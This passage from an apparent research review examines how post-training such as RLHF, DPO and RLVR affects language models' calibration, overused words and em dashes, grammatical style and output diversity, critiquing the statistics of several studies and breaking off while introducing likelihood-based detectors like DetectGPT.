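| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

A single temperature removed roughly 40% to 60% of the calibration error on familiar kinds of questions. On ARC-Challenge, it worked very well for Vicuna but hardly helped OLMo 2, so a temperature chosen on one set of questions can't be trusted on another.

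Retraining looks better in most of the table, but its advantage depends on the measure. Xiao and colleagues also measured calibration error across every answer option, not just the top one. On the familiar datasets, adjusting the temperature produced a lower error by this measure than retraining did for all four models.

Retraining didn't noticeably damage the models' chat answers. GPT-4 chose the retrained models' answers over the original models' between 46% and 62% of the time. A second version of the method, designed to raise accuracy as well, increased the Tülu model's accuracy on the familiar collections from 62% to 83%, but left a larger calibration error of 0.09.

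### RLVR and mathematics

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that RLVR increases overconfidence, even though it rewards answers only for being correct, not for matching human preferences. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on five sets of competition-style problems. They measured confidence both from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer and by asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

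| Measure | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE, token probabilities | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Overconfidence, token probabilities | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence, stated confidence | 0.426 | 0.363 |

The accuracy row comes from the runs that measured token probabilities. The overconfidence measure uses only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The published formula could never give a value larger than the ECE, but the reported values often are larger, so Ma and colleagues must have calculated the measure differently, perhaps by averaging over only the overconfident answers.

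The ECE improved because the model solved more problems. Overconfidence rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence, so only the first measure supports the conclusion that RLVR worsens it. The evidence that confidence became less informative is more consistent across the two measures. The chance that a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.80 to 0.75 for token probabilities, and from 0.61 to 0.53 for stated confidence, which is barely better than guessing.

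Qwen3-8B was already badly calibrated before RLVR, with an ECE above 0.3. Ma and colleagues call it a base model, but the version they used had already been post-trained, as had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they also tested. Their results therefore show that RLVR isn't the only cause of poor calibration on mathematics, but they don't show whether earlier post-training was a cause.

Nakkiran and colleagues provide the missing evidence from base models, which have only been pretrained. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics when they answered immediately, but poorly calibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first.

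So post-training is not the only thing that can spoil calibration, though these base models were underconfident, while post-training usually makes models overconfident. On school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even when it made up well under 100% of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a model can match its confidence to its accuracy only if it can predict its own answer before it starts writing, which it often can't do when the answer depends on a long calculation.

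To repair calibration during RLVR, Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence after each answer, and rewarded the answer and the confidence separately. The ECE fell to 0.128, with accuracy at 60.8%. An earlier method that combined both goals in one reward had a similar ECE of 0.139 but a lower accuracy of 56.5%.

### Calibration of answers and calibration of text

All of these tests compare confidence with correctness. Entropy calibration instead concerns the probability a model assigns to text, whether or not the text is true. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy, the average −log p per token over text it generates, with its log loss, the same average over human text. If the model's own text averages 2 bits per token and human text averages 3, its entropy is too low.

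A model can be well calibrated in one sense and not in the other. Suppose a model gives all its probability to the correct answer, Paris, when asked for the capital of France, but splits that probability evenly among 50 phrasings. Its output has an entropy of 5.6 bits, all of it from the phrasing. This also complicates the RLVR results, because a model that converges on one way of writing its solutions will give them higher token probabilities even if it gives no more probability to the final number.

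Base models do well on multiple-choice tests, but Cao and colleagues found that the models' entropy was higher than their log loss when they continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs. The gap grew as the text got longer, probably because small errors became part of the text the models had to continue. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported rising entropy in GPT-2. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy and raised the log loss on human text, and in the largest models the entropy ended up too low.

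Detectors that rely on likelihood depend on a model's calibration on text. They flag text to which a model assigns unusually high probability compared with human writing, without checking whether the text is correct. Lower entropy on a model's own text and higher log loss on human text both make that difference easier to measure, at least when the detector can use the same model's probabilities. GPT-4's rise in ECE was measured on single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions, so it isn't evidence that its prose became easier to detect.

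## Delve, the em dash and other changes of style

In early 2024, "delves" appeared in biomedical abstracts almost 70 times as often as in 2020. This is probably because scientists had begun writing with ChatGPT, which overuses this word and many others. Habits like this are easy to measure across many texts but much harder to trace to a particular stage of training.

### Finding the overused words

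Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. About 7,300 words had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024. Some, such as "omicron", had obvious reasons to spread, so Juzek and Ward went through the fastest-rising words by hand until they had 50 with no obvious explanation. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals, including "delves", "intricate", "showcasing" and "underscores".

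ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" 183 times per million words, compared with 0.3 times in PubMed. Word use changed quickly from one model to the next. Given the same summaries, GPT-4o mini used "delves" only 23 times per million words, but it used "underscores" 1,049 times per million, up from 60 in ChatGPT-3.5.

Juzek and Ward considered several causes: the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data, the network's architecture, algorithms such as the tokenizer, the scientific style of the request, and RLHF. They found the words to be far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and preprint abstracts than in ChatGPT's output, which makes the pretraining data an unlikely source. They also checked a popular theory that "delve" is common in Nigerian English and reached ChatGPT through raters who speak it. They found no sign of this in a collection of the world's Englishes, but the collection has only about a million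 words for most varieties, too few to measure a word this rare.

They could not separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of RLHF. In their closest attempt, they ran the human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions through the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and measured the entropy per word. For the base model, it was about the same on both (1.62 and 1.63). For the chat model, it was 1.05 on the human abstracts and 0.89 on ChatGPT's. The two models share an architecture, so the difference must come from post-training, but the chat model had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. ChatGPT's abstracts also differ from human ones in many ways besides these 21 words.

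Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but they tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT. Another weakness of the test was that ChatGPT had been told to include words such as "surpasses" whether or not they suited the paper, which probably made some abstracts worse.

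### One model before and after human feedback

Juzek and Ward's next study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B. They gave both models the first half of each of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, with the same instruction to continue. After GPT-4o had removed stray comments and repetitive loops, each model's output came to more than two million words. The table shows some of the words whose frequency increased most, in occurrences per million words.

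| Word | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

A rate of 0.6 per million means the word appeared about once in all of the base model's output, so the size of these increases is very uncertain. "Radar" is on the list only because several abstracts were about radar and the Instruct model stayed on topic. But the general pattern is solid. Of the 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common than in the real second halves of the abstracts. The list also includes 28 of 32 words that earlier research had identified as typical of chatbots.

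Juzek and Ward attribute the change mainly to what they call learning from human feedback, which for Llama 3 means DPO. They acknowledge that the Instruct model also went through instruction tuning, safety training and tool-use training, but argue that none of these is known to cause overuse of words. That is a weak reason to rule out instruction tuning, since the examples used at that stage can pass on another model's overused words.

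### Do people prefer text with these words?

Juzek and Ward imitated the rating task to connect the words to human preferences more directly. They gave each word a score equal to its percentage increase in frequency from the base model to the Instruct model, divided by 1,000, and added up the scores in each text. "Nuanced" adds about 8.3 to a text's score, "revolutionize" adds 1.16 and "of" adds almost nothing.

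The researchers reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had the Instruct model write 500 versions of each. They discarded versions that were too long or too short, or that contained any of the 21 words from the first study, since participants might recognize "delve" as a sign of AI. Among the remaining 8,710, they paired high-scoring and low-scoring versions of the same abstract and kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences in score. The high-scoring versions had an average score of 7.2 and an average length of 105 words, compared with 1.7 and 104 words for the low-scoring versions.

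Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants from Global South countries where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. About 90% were from Africa. The researchers excluded 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

Even such a slight preference could have a large effect on a model. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.1. If the two versions started out equally likely, fully optimizing the RLHF objective with β = 0.05 would make the preferred version almost seven times as likely as the other.

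It is less clear that the preference exists. Juzek and Ward's main test gives p < 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, and they take its estimate of 0.524, with a z-score of 33.2, as confirmation. But that z-score measures the distance from zero, and a participant with no preference would score 0.5. The implied standard error is about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5. If there were no preference, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

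Participants seem to have disliked "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. They chose the high-scoring version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after the experiment, and suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out the way "delve" had. If so, the choices of participants who know how chatbots write are poor evidence of what raters preferred before these words became notorious.

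If the preference is real, it could come from who the raters are. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so models may be spreading the preferences of a younger generation. The raters' regional varieties of English could also matter, although the evidence so far doesn't support this. Alternatively, the preference could come from the task, because people who skim unfamiliar text under time pressure may treat certain words as a sign of quality, whatever their age or dialect.

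Juzek and Ward leave this question open, and their experiment couldn't have answered it because all the participants came from a similar population and did the same task. Giving the same 30 pairs to people in Britain or the United States would test the first explanation, and giving them to biomedical scientists with plenty of time to read them would test the second.

### Grammar

Raters might reward constructions as well as words. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the habit of correcting oneself for emphasis, as in "not a setback but an opportunity", and names RLHF as probably the decisive cause. The paper acknowledges that it extrapolates this from Juzek and Ward's work on single words, because it compares instruct models with people but not with base models.

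Reinhart and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, tested six models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and both the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. They gave each model about 500 words from each of several thousand human texts, including news, fiction, blogs, podcasts and academic articles, and had it write the next 500. They then counted 66 grammatical and stylistic features and compared each continuation with what the human author had written next.

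The instruct models used present participial clauses, as in "She left the house, locking the door behind her", two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalizations, nouns such as "development" and "robustness" that are made from verbs or adjectives, 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o used passives that don't name who did something, such as "the model was fitted", at about half the human rate. On all three features, the base versions of Llama 3 were closer to the human rates.

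The base models' word frequencies were also the closest to the human authors', while GPT-4o used "tapestry", "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as the human authors did. Some habits differ between model families. For example, Llama 3 joins clauses with "and" more often than people do, while GPT-4o does so less often. Classifiers can use such differences to tell which model wrote a text.

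The instruct models received a request to continue the human text in the same style, tone and diction, while the base models received only the text. Part of the difference between their outputs may therefore come from the prompt format, which also affects diversity. But the request should have made the instruct models' outputs more human-like, and they were still further from the human texts than the base models' outputs were.

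Later comparisons mostly agree. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that nearly all of the models it tested still overused participial clauses and nominalizations in every type of writing. Only Alibaba's Qwen models were exceptions, and only in fiction. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared texts on dimensions of style, such as how conversational or formal they are, and found that the base version of Llama 3.1 was closest to human writing. In the same study, when GPT-3.5 Turbo continued texts, it did very well at a sampling temperature of 1 but came second to last at 0.

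The choice of measure can even reverse the effect. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) examined how much of the grammar of a previous conversation turn reappears in a model's reply. In all eight pairs of base and instruct models, the instruct model's replies overlapped more. But they also overlapped more with unrelated turns, because they contained more grammatical structure that could match. After a correction for this, the base models were more likely to reuse a given construction.

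### The em dash

Readers probably associate AI with the em dash more than with any grammatical construction. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) measured how often twelve instruct models from five providers use it. Each model wrote 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, first without restrictions and then with an instruction to write flowing prose without Markdown, the plain-text code for headings, lists and bold type. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words for eight of the models.

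| Model | Provider | No restrictions | Markdown forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Meta | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Meta | 0.00 | 0.00 |

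Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, but the essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. Every model in the table that used em dashes fell within that range when it wrote without restrictions, so an essay's em dash rate doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote it.

In another test, Freeburg told four of the models not to use em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped completely, but GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 used 1.57. In essays of up to 5,000 words, GPT-4.1 used 6.97 per 1,000 words despite the ban.

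Freeburg calls the em dash a signature of how each provider fine-tunes its models. Meta's models are distinctive in using no em dashes across about 40,000 words. But OpenAI's rates range from 1.43 to 10.62, so any such signature is specific to a model version rather than a company. According to Freeburg, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that the company adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes to suit users. Such adjustments could change the rate regardless of what raters preferred.

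Freeburg's explanation for the em dash habit is mostly conjecture. Freeburg proposes that models learn from huge amounts of Markdown, where hyphens and dashes mark boundaries between parts of a text, and that they carry this structure into prose as em dashes. In this account, RLHF then strengthens or weakens the habit. However, the em dash isn't part of Markdown's syntax, and Freeburg did not count how dashes are used in any training corpus. Freeburg also discusses two rival explanations, that the dashes come from digitized nineteenth-century books and that raters think they sound educated.

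According to the theory, models told to avoid Markdown keep their em dashes because an em dash doesn't count as formatting. This fits the results for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, but the same instruction removed 98% of Claude Opus 4.6's em dashes and all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

The only comparison with a base model used Llama 3.1 8B. The base version wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the Instruct version wrote none in 9,241. The base rate is well below the average of the human essays, and any model that imitates human text will write an occasional dash, so the four dashes are weak evidence for Freeburg's claim that training on Markdown created a latent tendency to use them. In this family, post-training reduced em dashes and also cut Markdown features from 28 to 5. Without the base versions of GPT-4.1 or Claude, nobody outside the companies can tell whether post-training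 increased em dashes in those models. Freeburg also uses "RLHF" as shorthand for all of post-training, so the results don't isolate the effect of preference judgments.

### A study that found no significant difference

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, rejects the idea that post-training causes the typical AI style. Mahapatra had 13 models produce 1,000 texts each at temperature 0.7 and counted how often 24 features appeared, including headings, lists, punctuation marks and phrases such as "delve into" and "in conclusion". Each feature's frequency was then divided by its frequency in a large text corpus, so a ratio of 1 means that the feature is as common in the model's texts as in the corpus. The table shows the average ratio over all features for the four pairs of base and instruct models.

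| Pair | Base | Instruct | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

Because no change was statistically significant, Mahapatra concludes that post-training doesn't make the style worse. But the average more than doubled in three of the four pairs. A non-significant result means only that the test couldn't rule out chance, and this test was unlikely to do so.

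A few features dominate the average. OLMo 2 Instruct's ratio for headings is 2,097, which accounts for about 87 of its average of 104.6. If only one of the 24 features differs between two models, an ordinary t-test across the features gives t = 1 and a p-value of about 0.33, however large the difference, because that feature increases the average and the spread by the same proportion. If Mahapatra used a test of this kind, even a thirteenfold increase could easily produce a p-value of 0.26.

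Juzek and Ward studied the same Llama 3.2 pair and found hundreds of words whose frequency increased significantly. They tested each word separately, using more than two million words per model, so one extreme feature couldn't obscure changes in the others. The two results are compatible because many individual words can change while an average of 24 mixed features is too noisy to show a significant difference.

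The corpus used for comparison determines how much each feature counts. Mahapatra compared OLMo 2 with a sample of Dolma, the Allen Institute's training corpus, and most of the other models with a sample of the Pile, a public corpus from 2020. Markdown headings are about 800 times rarer in the Dolma sample than in the Pile sample. If Mahapatra had compared OLMo 2 Instruct with the Pile, its ratio for headings would have been about 2.6 instead of 2,097. Both models in a pair have the same baseline, so the baseline can't create a difference in any single feature, but it can let one feature dominate the average.

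The baseline also affects which features appear to be suppressed. Semicolons are six times as common in the Pile as in Dolma, probably in part because the Pile contains a lot of code. Mahapatra reports that models use semicolons at only 3% of the baseline rate and em dashes at 18%. But the human essays that Freeburg counted had about eight times as many em dashes per 1,000 words as the Pile has per 1,000 tokens, so em dashes could be far more common in a model's output than in the Pile and still less common than in those essays.

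Baselines can't explain every disagreement about the em dash. Mahapatra's figures imply that GPT-4o mini wrote about 0.5 em dashes per 1,000 tokens, whereas Freeburg found 4.16 per 1,000 words in the same model. Both asked for essay-like texts, so the gap must come from differences in how they prompted the model or counted the dashes.

Mahapatra used 15 requests for formal explanation, such as an analysis of the benefits and drawbacks of remote work. Mahapatra argues that this "context shift" explains much of the AI style, because people also use headings and "in conclusion" more in formal essays than in text at large. This is plausible, and it would raise the ratios of both base and instruct models, but it means that the ratios largely measure the difference between essays and an average document. Reinhart and colleagues, like Juzek and Ward, avoided this problem by comparing each continuation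 with the rest of the same human text.

Their prompts also included a long passage of human writing for the base models to continue. A one-sentence request gives a base model little information about what kind of document to produce, so its output may drift or become repetitive. Reinhart and colleagues found one text in which Llama 3 8B wrote the name "Deborah" 308 times. Base models probably look more human when they continue human writing than when they answer a request, which would make the effect of post-training look larger in studies that use continuations than in studies that use requests.

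Mahapatra's list has no participial clauses or nominalizations, so the study doesn't contradict the findings on grammar. It does challenge the claim that post-training is responsible for "delve". The highest ratio for "delve into" came from a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, which used the phrase 178 times as often as the Pile. The phrase is so rare in the Pile that the sample would contain only about 18 examples, and a few repetitive outputs could have inflated the model's rate. Llama's pretraining data, which is newer than the Pile, may also have included text written by chatbots, and a base model could pick up their vocabulary from it before any post-training of its own.

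The average ratio is also a poor measure of how human a text sounds, because a feature at twice the human rate and another that never appears average out to 1. Mahapatra's proposed remedy, which adds a reward for entropy during pretraining, illustrates this. The small model Mahapatra recommends had an average ratio of 0.78, closer to 1 than all but one of the 13 models in the main comparison. But it had become far worse at predicting human writing, with its perplexity (the effective number of tokens it was choosing between) rising from 48 to 787.

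In both Llama pairs, the instruct version had RLHF in addition to instruction tuning. Mahapatra says the pairs therefore isolate the effect of RLHF, but the two models in each pair also differ by the instruction tuning. Counting overused words and participial clauses in the outputs of OLMo 2's intermediate checkpoints, with human text as the prompt, would show whether the style changes before or after the model is first trained on preference judgments.

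## Poems, character names and open questions as tests for mode collapse

Most companies don't reveal the probabilities behind their chatbots' answers, but anyone can ask a chatbot for the same thing many times and compare the results. Hamilton did this with a few thousand GPT-3 stories, and newer studies use up to a million texts. Repetition is easy to find at that scale, but it is harder to decide how much is normal and which stage of training caused it.

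### A million poems

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write about 1.13 million English poems. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics from the Poetry Foundation's online collection. For each of the 3,720 combinations, 19 models each wrote a request for a poem, so that no single wording could determine the results. Each of the 16 models then wrote one poem per request.

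The main measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct content words two poems share divided by the number of distinct content words across both. Given the same request for a haiku about incarceration, one model began "Cold stone walls confine" and another began "Cold steel walls confine". The two haiku share 3 of 19 content words, a similarity of 0.16, which is also the average for two haiku on the same topic by a single model. Couplets averaged 0.08, and the other forms fell between couplets and haiku.

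Word counts showed which words the models overuse. "Light" appeared in more than 40% of every model's poems. Other words were common in only one model family. For example, "plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of Gemma 3's poems but in no more than 2% of any other model's. Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

Rhymes were concentrated too. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 published poems by people. Matthews and Hamilton warn that this collection is much smaller than the models' and covers a different mix of forms and topics. The difference in size probably exaggerates the gap, because the top 1% of a larger vocabulary usually covers more of the text. Under Zipf's law, for example, the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as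 frequent, and so on. The top 1% of words would then cover 53% of a text with 10,000 distinct words and 60% of one with 50,000. Drawing 1,442 poems at random from each model would have made the comparison fairer.

Matthews and Hamilton call the models "lazy" because even the least varied one rhymed 3,794 different words. The models can therefore produce rare rhymes, but a user who asks for five poems will mostly see the common ones. The study tested only finished instruct models, each at its default sampling settings, so it can't show whether preference training, or any other post-training, made the poems repetitive.

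### Characters named Elara

Names are easier to count than ideas. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. They calculated the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name:

SR = Σᵢ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [ N(N − 1) ]

Here cᵢ is the number of characters with name i, and N is the total number of characters. If four of ten characters are named Elara, two are named Elias and the rest have unique names, the result is 14/90, or about 0.16.

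Without special instructions, the average was 7.3%, the same as if each model chose evenly among about 14 names. Birth registers provided a rough human baseline. In French stories, 16.6% of characters were named Leo, compared with 0.7% of French babies. But novelists don't choose names the way parents do, and the study didn't measure how often names recur in human fiction.

Forbidding each model's 20 favourite names lowered the average to about 1.6%, but new favourites appeared, such as Gemma's "Hemlock". Most of the remaining matches involved names that had been rare before the ban, so a test limited to Elara and other known favourites would have missed them. The models also used more invented names, and the share of characters in English stories whose name appears in US records fell from 52% to 20%.

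The best remedy, which builds on verbalized sampling and rejects names the model has already overused, cut the chance of a match to 0.4%. A milder version lowered the average embedding similarity between whole stories by only 0.013, so a model can stop reusing names and still write very similar stories.

This study didn't compare any model with its own base version either. But Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Sil Hamilton and David Mimno, who traced one pattern, stories with a character named Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. A name that a model often uses can therefore come from its training texts, whether or not raters like the name.

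### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Switching to another chatbot gives a user new ideas only if the two chatbots' ideas differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) therefore measured repetition within each model separately from similarity between models. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (Allen School, 2026).

Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended questions from real chat logs and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They reported detailed results for 25 of the models. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

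These numbers look high next to the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for answers to different questions, which they describe as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a better baseline by comparing answers to the same question that express different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because ordinary pairs of answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

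The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. A two-dimensional plot of the answers showed one cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the image in each of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the answers, weaving appeared in only 3.3%, and many other images appeared rarely. The answers were still strongly concentrated, but on one idea instead of two.

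Average similarity can't reveal this pattern. Suppose two river metaphors have a similarity of 0.86 and any other pair of answers has 0.70. If 80% of the answers are about rivers and the rest are all different, 64% of pairs contain two river metaphors, and the average is 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.36 × 0.70, or about 0.80. A set in which every pair has a similarity of 0.80 has the same average but no dominant idea.

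People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may simply reflect human writing. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) provides some of the missing human data. On its prompts, the average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. The gap of 0.20 between the first and last figures shows how much more similar answers are when many people consult one chatbot instead of thinking for themselves. But it exaggerates how repetitive a model is compared with an individual writer, because nobody asked the same person twice. The gap between different models and different people is 0.09.

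Repetition within models can also rise while similarity between models falls. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied 25 measures to five model families with releases from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21.

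### Where the rivers come from

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked successive checkpoints of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 the same 100 questions. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between responses was already above 0.7 for most questions, and DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly. This fits the earlier results for Olmo 3's Think route, although a similarity of 0.7 isn't strong evidence of collapse if responses with different ideas can also score that high.

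To find out whether supervised fine-tuning creates a model's favourite ideas, researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. The model still had a clear favourite image for four of the five. The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the model's existing favourite, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the metaphors the model then wrote. The model didn't adopt unlikely images, such as time as a sandwich.

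Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their own results contradict the claim that it can't introduce convergence, because five to seven copies of the unlikely time metaphor were enough for a model to learn it. Real training data can contain thousands of similar texts, as the lighthouse stories show. The experiment is better evidence that a base model's tendencies can survive fine-tuning and become more visible. With some prompts, base models converged on the same images without any fine-tuning.

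### Simulated people and real people

A group can give varied answers even when its members are all alike. Suppose half of a group's answers to "What colour is freedom?" are blue and half are white. Half the people might always say blue and the other half always white, or everyone might choose at random each time. Asking everyone twice distinguishes these cases, because nobody changes their answer if their choices are fixed, while about half do if they choose at random.

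Murthy, Ullman and Hu applied this idea to language models that imitate survey respondents in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024). They simulated 150 respondents with each model and asked each respondent twice which colour it associated with each of 199 words. They measured how much the variation within respondents differed from the variation between them. People scored 15.82 in an earlier experiment, and every model scored lower.

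Raising the temperature helped little, probably because it makes every simulated respondent less consistent without giving any a distinct point of view. Describing a respondent's age, home town and job in the prompt helped less than adding unrelated or scrambled sentences.

Preference training lowered the score by about 0.5 on average, which is small compared with the human score. The study is from November 2024 and uses only models with 7 billion parameters. In four of the five pairs, the preference judgments came from an AI instead of people. The fifth pair was the base Llama 2 and its RLHF version, but the base model gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues excluded it. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about human feedback in particular.

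### Repetition as a clue to training data

Repetition can also suggest which problems a model was trained on. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics with RLVR. To measure how uniform its mathematical reasoning became, they counted three-word fragments of that reasoning that recurred in at least half of the answers to a problem. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose more for problems in the training data (from 856 to 4,673) than for new ones (from 840 to 3,476).

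Their detector collects 32 answers to a problem and calculates the edit distance between every pair, meaning the share of the text that would have to change to turn one answer into the other. It then finds the distance from each answer to its nearest neighbour and averages the ten smallest of these distances. A low average suggests that the problem was in the training data.

Using nearest neighbours matters because RLVR usually left the model with several standard solutions instead of one. If 32 answers form four groups of eight nearly identical solutions, fewer than a quarter of the pairs are from the same group, so the average distance between answers can stay high even though the distance from each answer to its nearest neighbour is close to zero.

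Across eight models, the detector averaged an AUROC of 0.70, ranging from 0.57 to 0.80. That is better than the 0.60 of a method based on token probabilities, but too weak to prove that a model has seen a particular problem. For four of the models, the unseen problems came mostly from difficult competitions, so differences in difficulty may have raised the detector's AUROC. The average was 0.68 for the four models in a more controlled test.

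Rewording the training problems barely affected the detector. So in a test of mode collapse, a model may give uniform answers to a popular question, even a reworded one, simply because it was trained on that question.

### A procedure for diagnosing mode collapse

Together, these studies suggest a procedure that none of them fully followed.

| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Collect at least 50 answers to each of many new prompts | Chance, an odd wording, or practice on the test question |
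| Repeat at several temperatures and discard incoherent answers | Sameness caused by the settings, or variety that is only nonsense |
| Measure both wording and meaning | Paraphrases that look varied, or different ideas that look alike because they share a topic |
| Ask many people the same questions | Questions to which people also mostly give one answer |
| Test the base model and the checkpoints after it | Habits that existed before preference training |

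The test needs more samples to find rarer answers. If an answer has a probability of 5%, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time, and 50 samples will miss it about 8% of the time. The sample should be the same size for every model and for people, since many measures of variety depend on sample size.

Embeddings alone are a poor measure of meaning. When Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of answers, embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with how similar people found the meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation to 0.61. Embedding similarity was almost unrelated to how similar people found the form. Labelling the main idea of each answer, as with the time metaphors, also shows whether one idea dominates.

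Human answers have become difficult to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but didn't use the results as a baseline, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Answers written before chatbots existed would avoid this problem, but they exist only for questions that someone had already asked.

Only the comparison between checkpoints directly tests the effect of preference training. Base models often need a few worked examples before they answer a question, and those examples can make the answers less varied. The later checkpoints should therefore be tested with the same examples and no chat template, as well as in their normal format.

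## One Llama model before and after RLHF, as seen by detectors

A detector usually has only one text, so it has to find signs of machine writing within that text and can't check whether a model repeats itself across answers. If post-training concentrates a model's probabilities, its text should contain more high-probability words and be easier for a likelihood-based detector to catch. Xu and Zubiaga tested this on a Llama model before and after RLHF and got opposite results on two tasks.

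### How Fast-DetectGPT scores a text

Likelihood alone is a poor signal because an unusual subject can make a text improbable. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares each text with about a hundred slightly altered versions of itself. A machine-written text is usually more probable than its altered versions, while a human text can be more or less probable. The method works, but it requires running a language model on every version.

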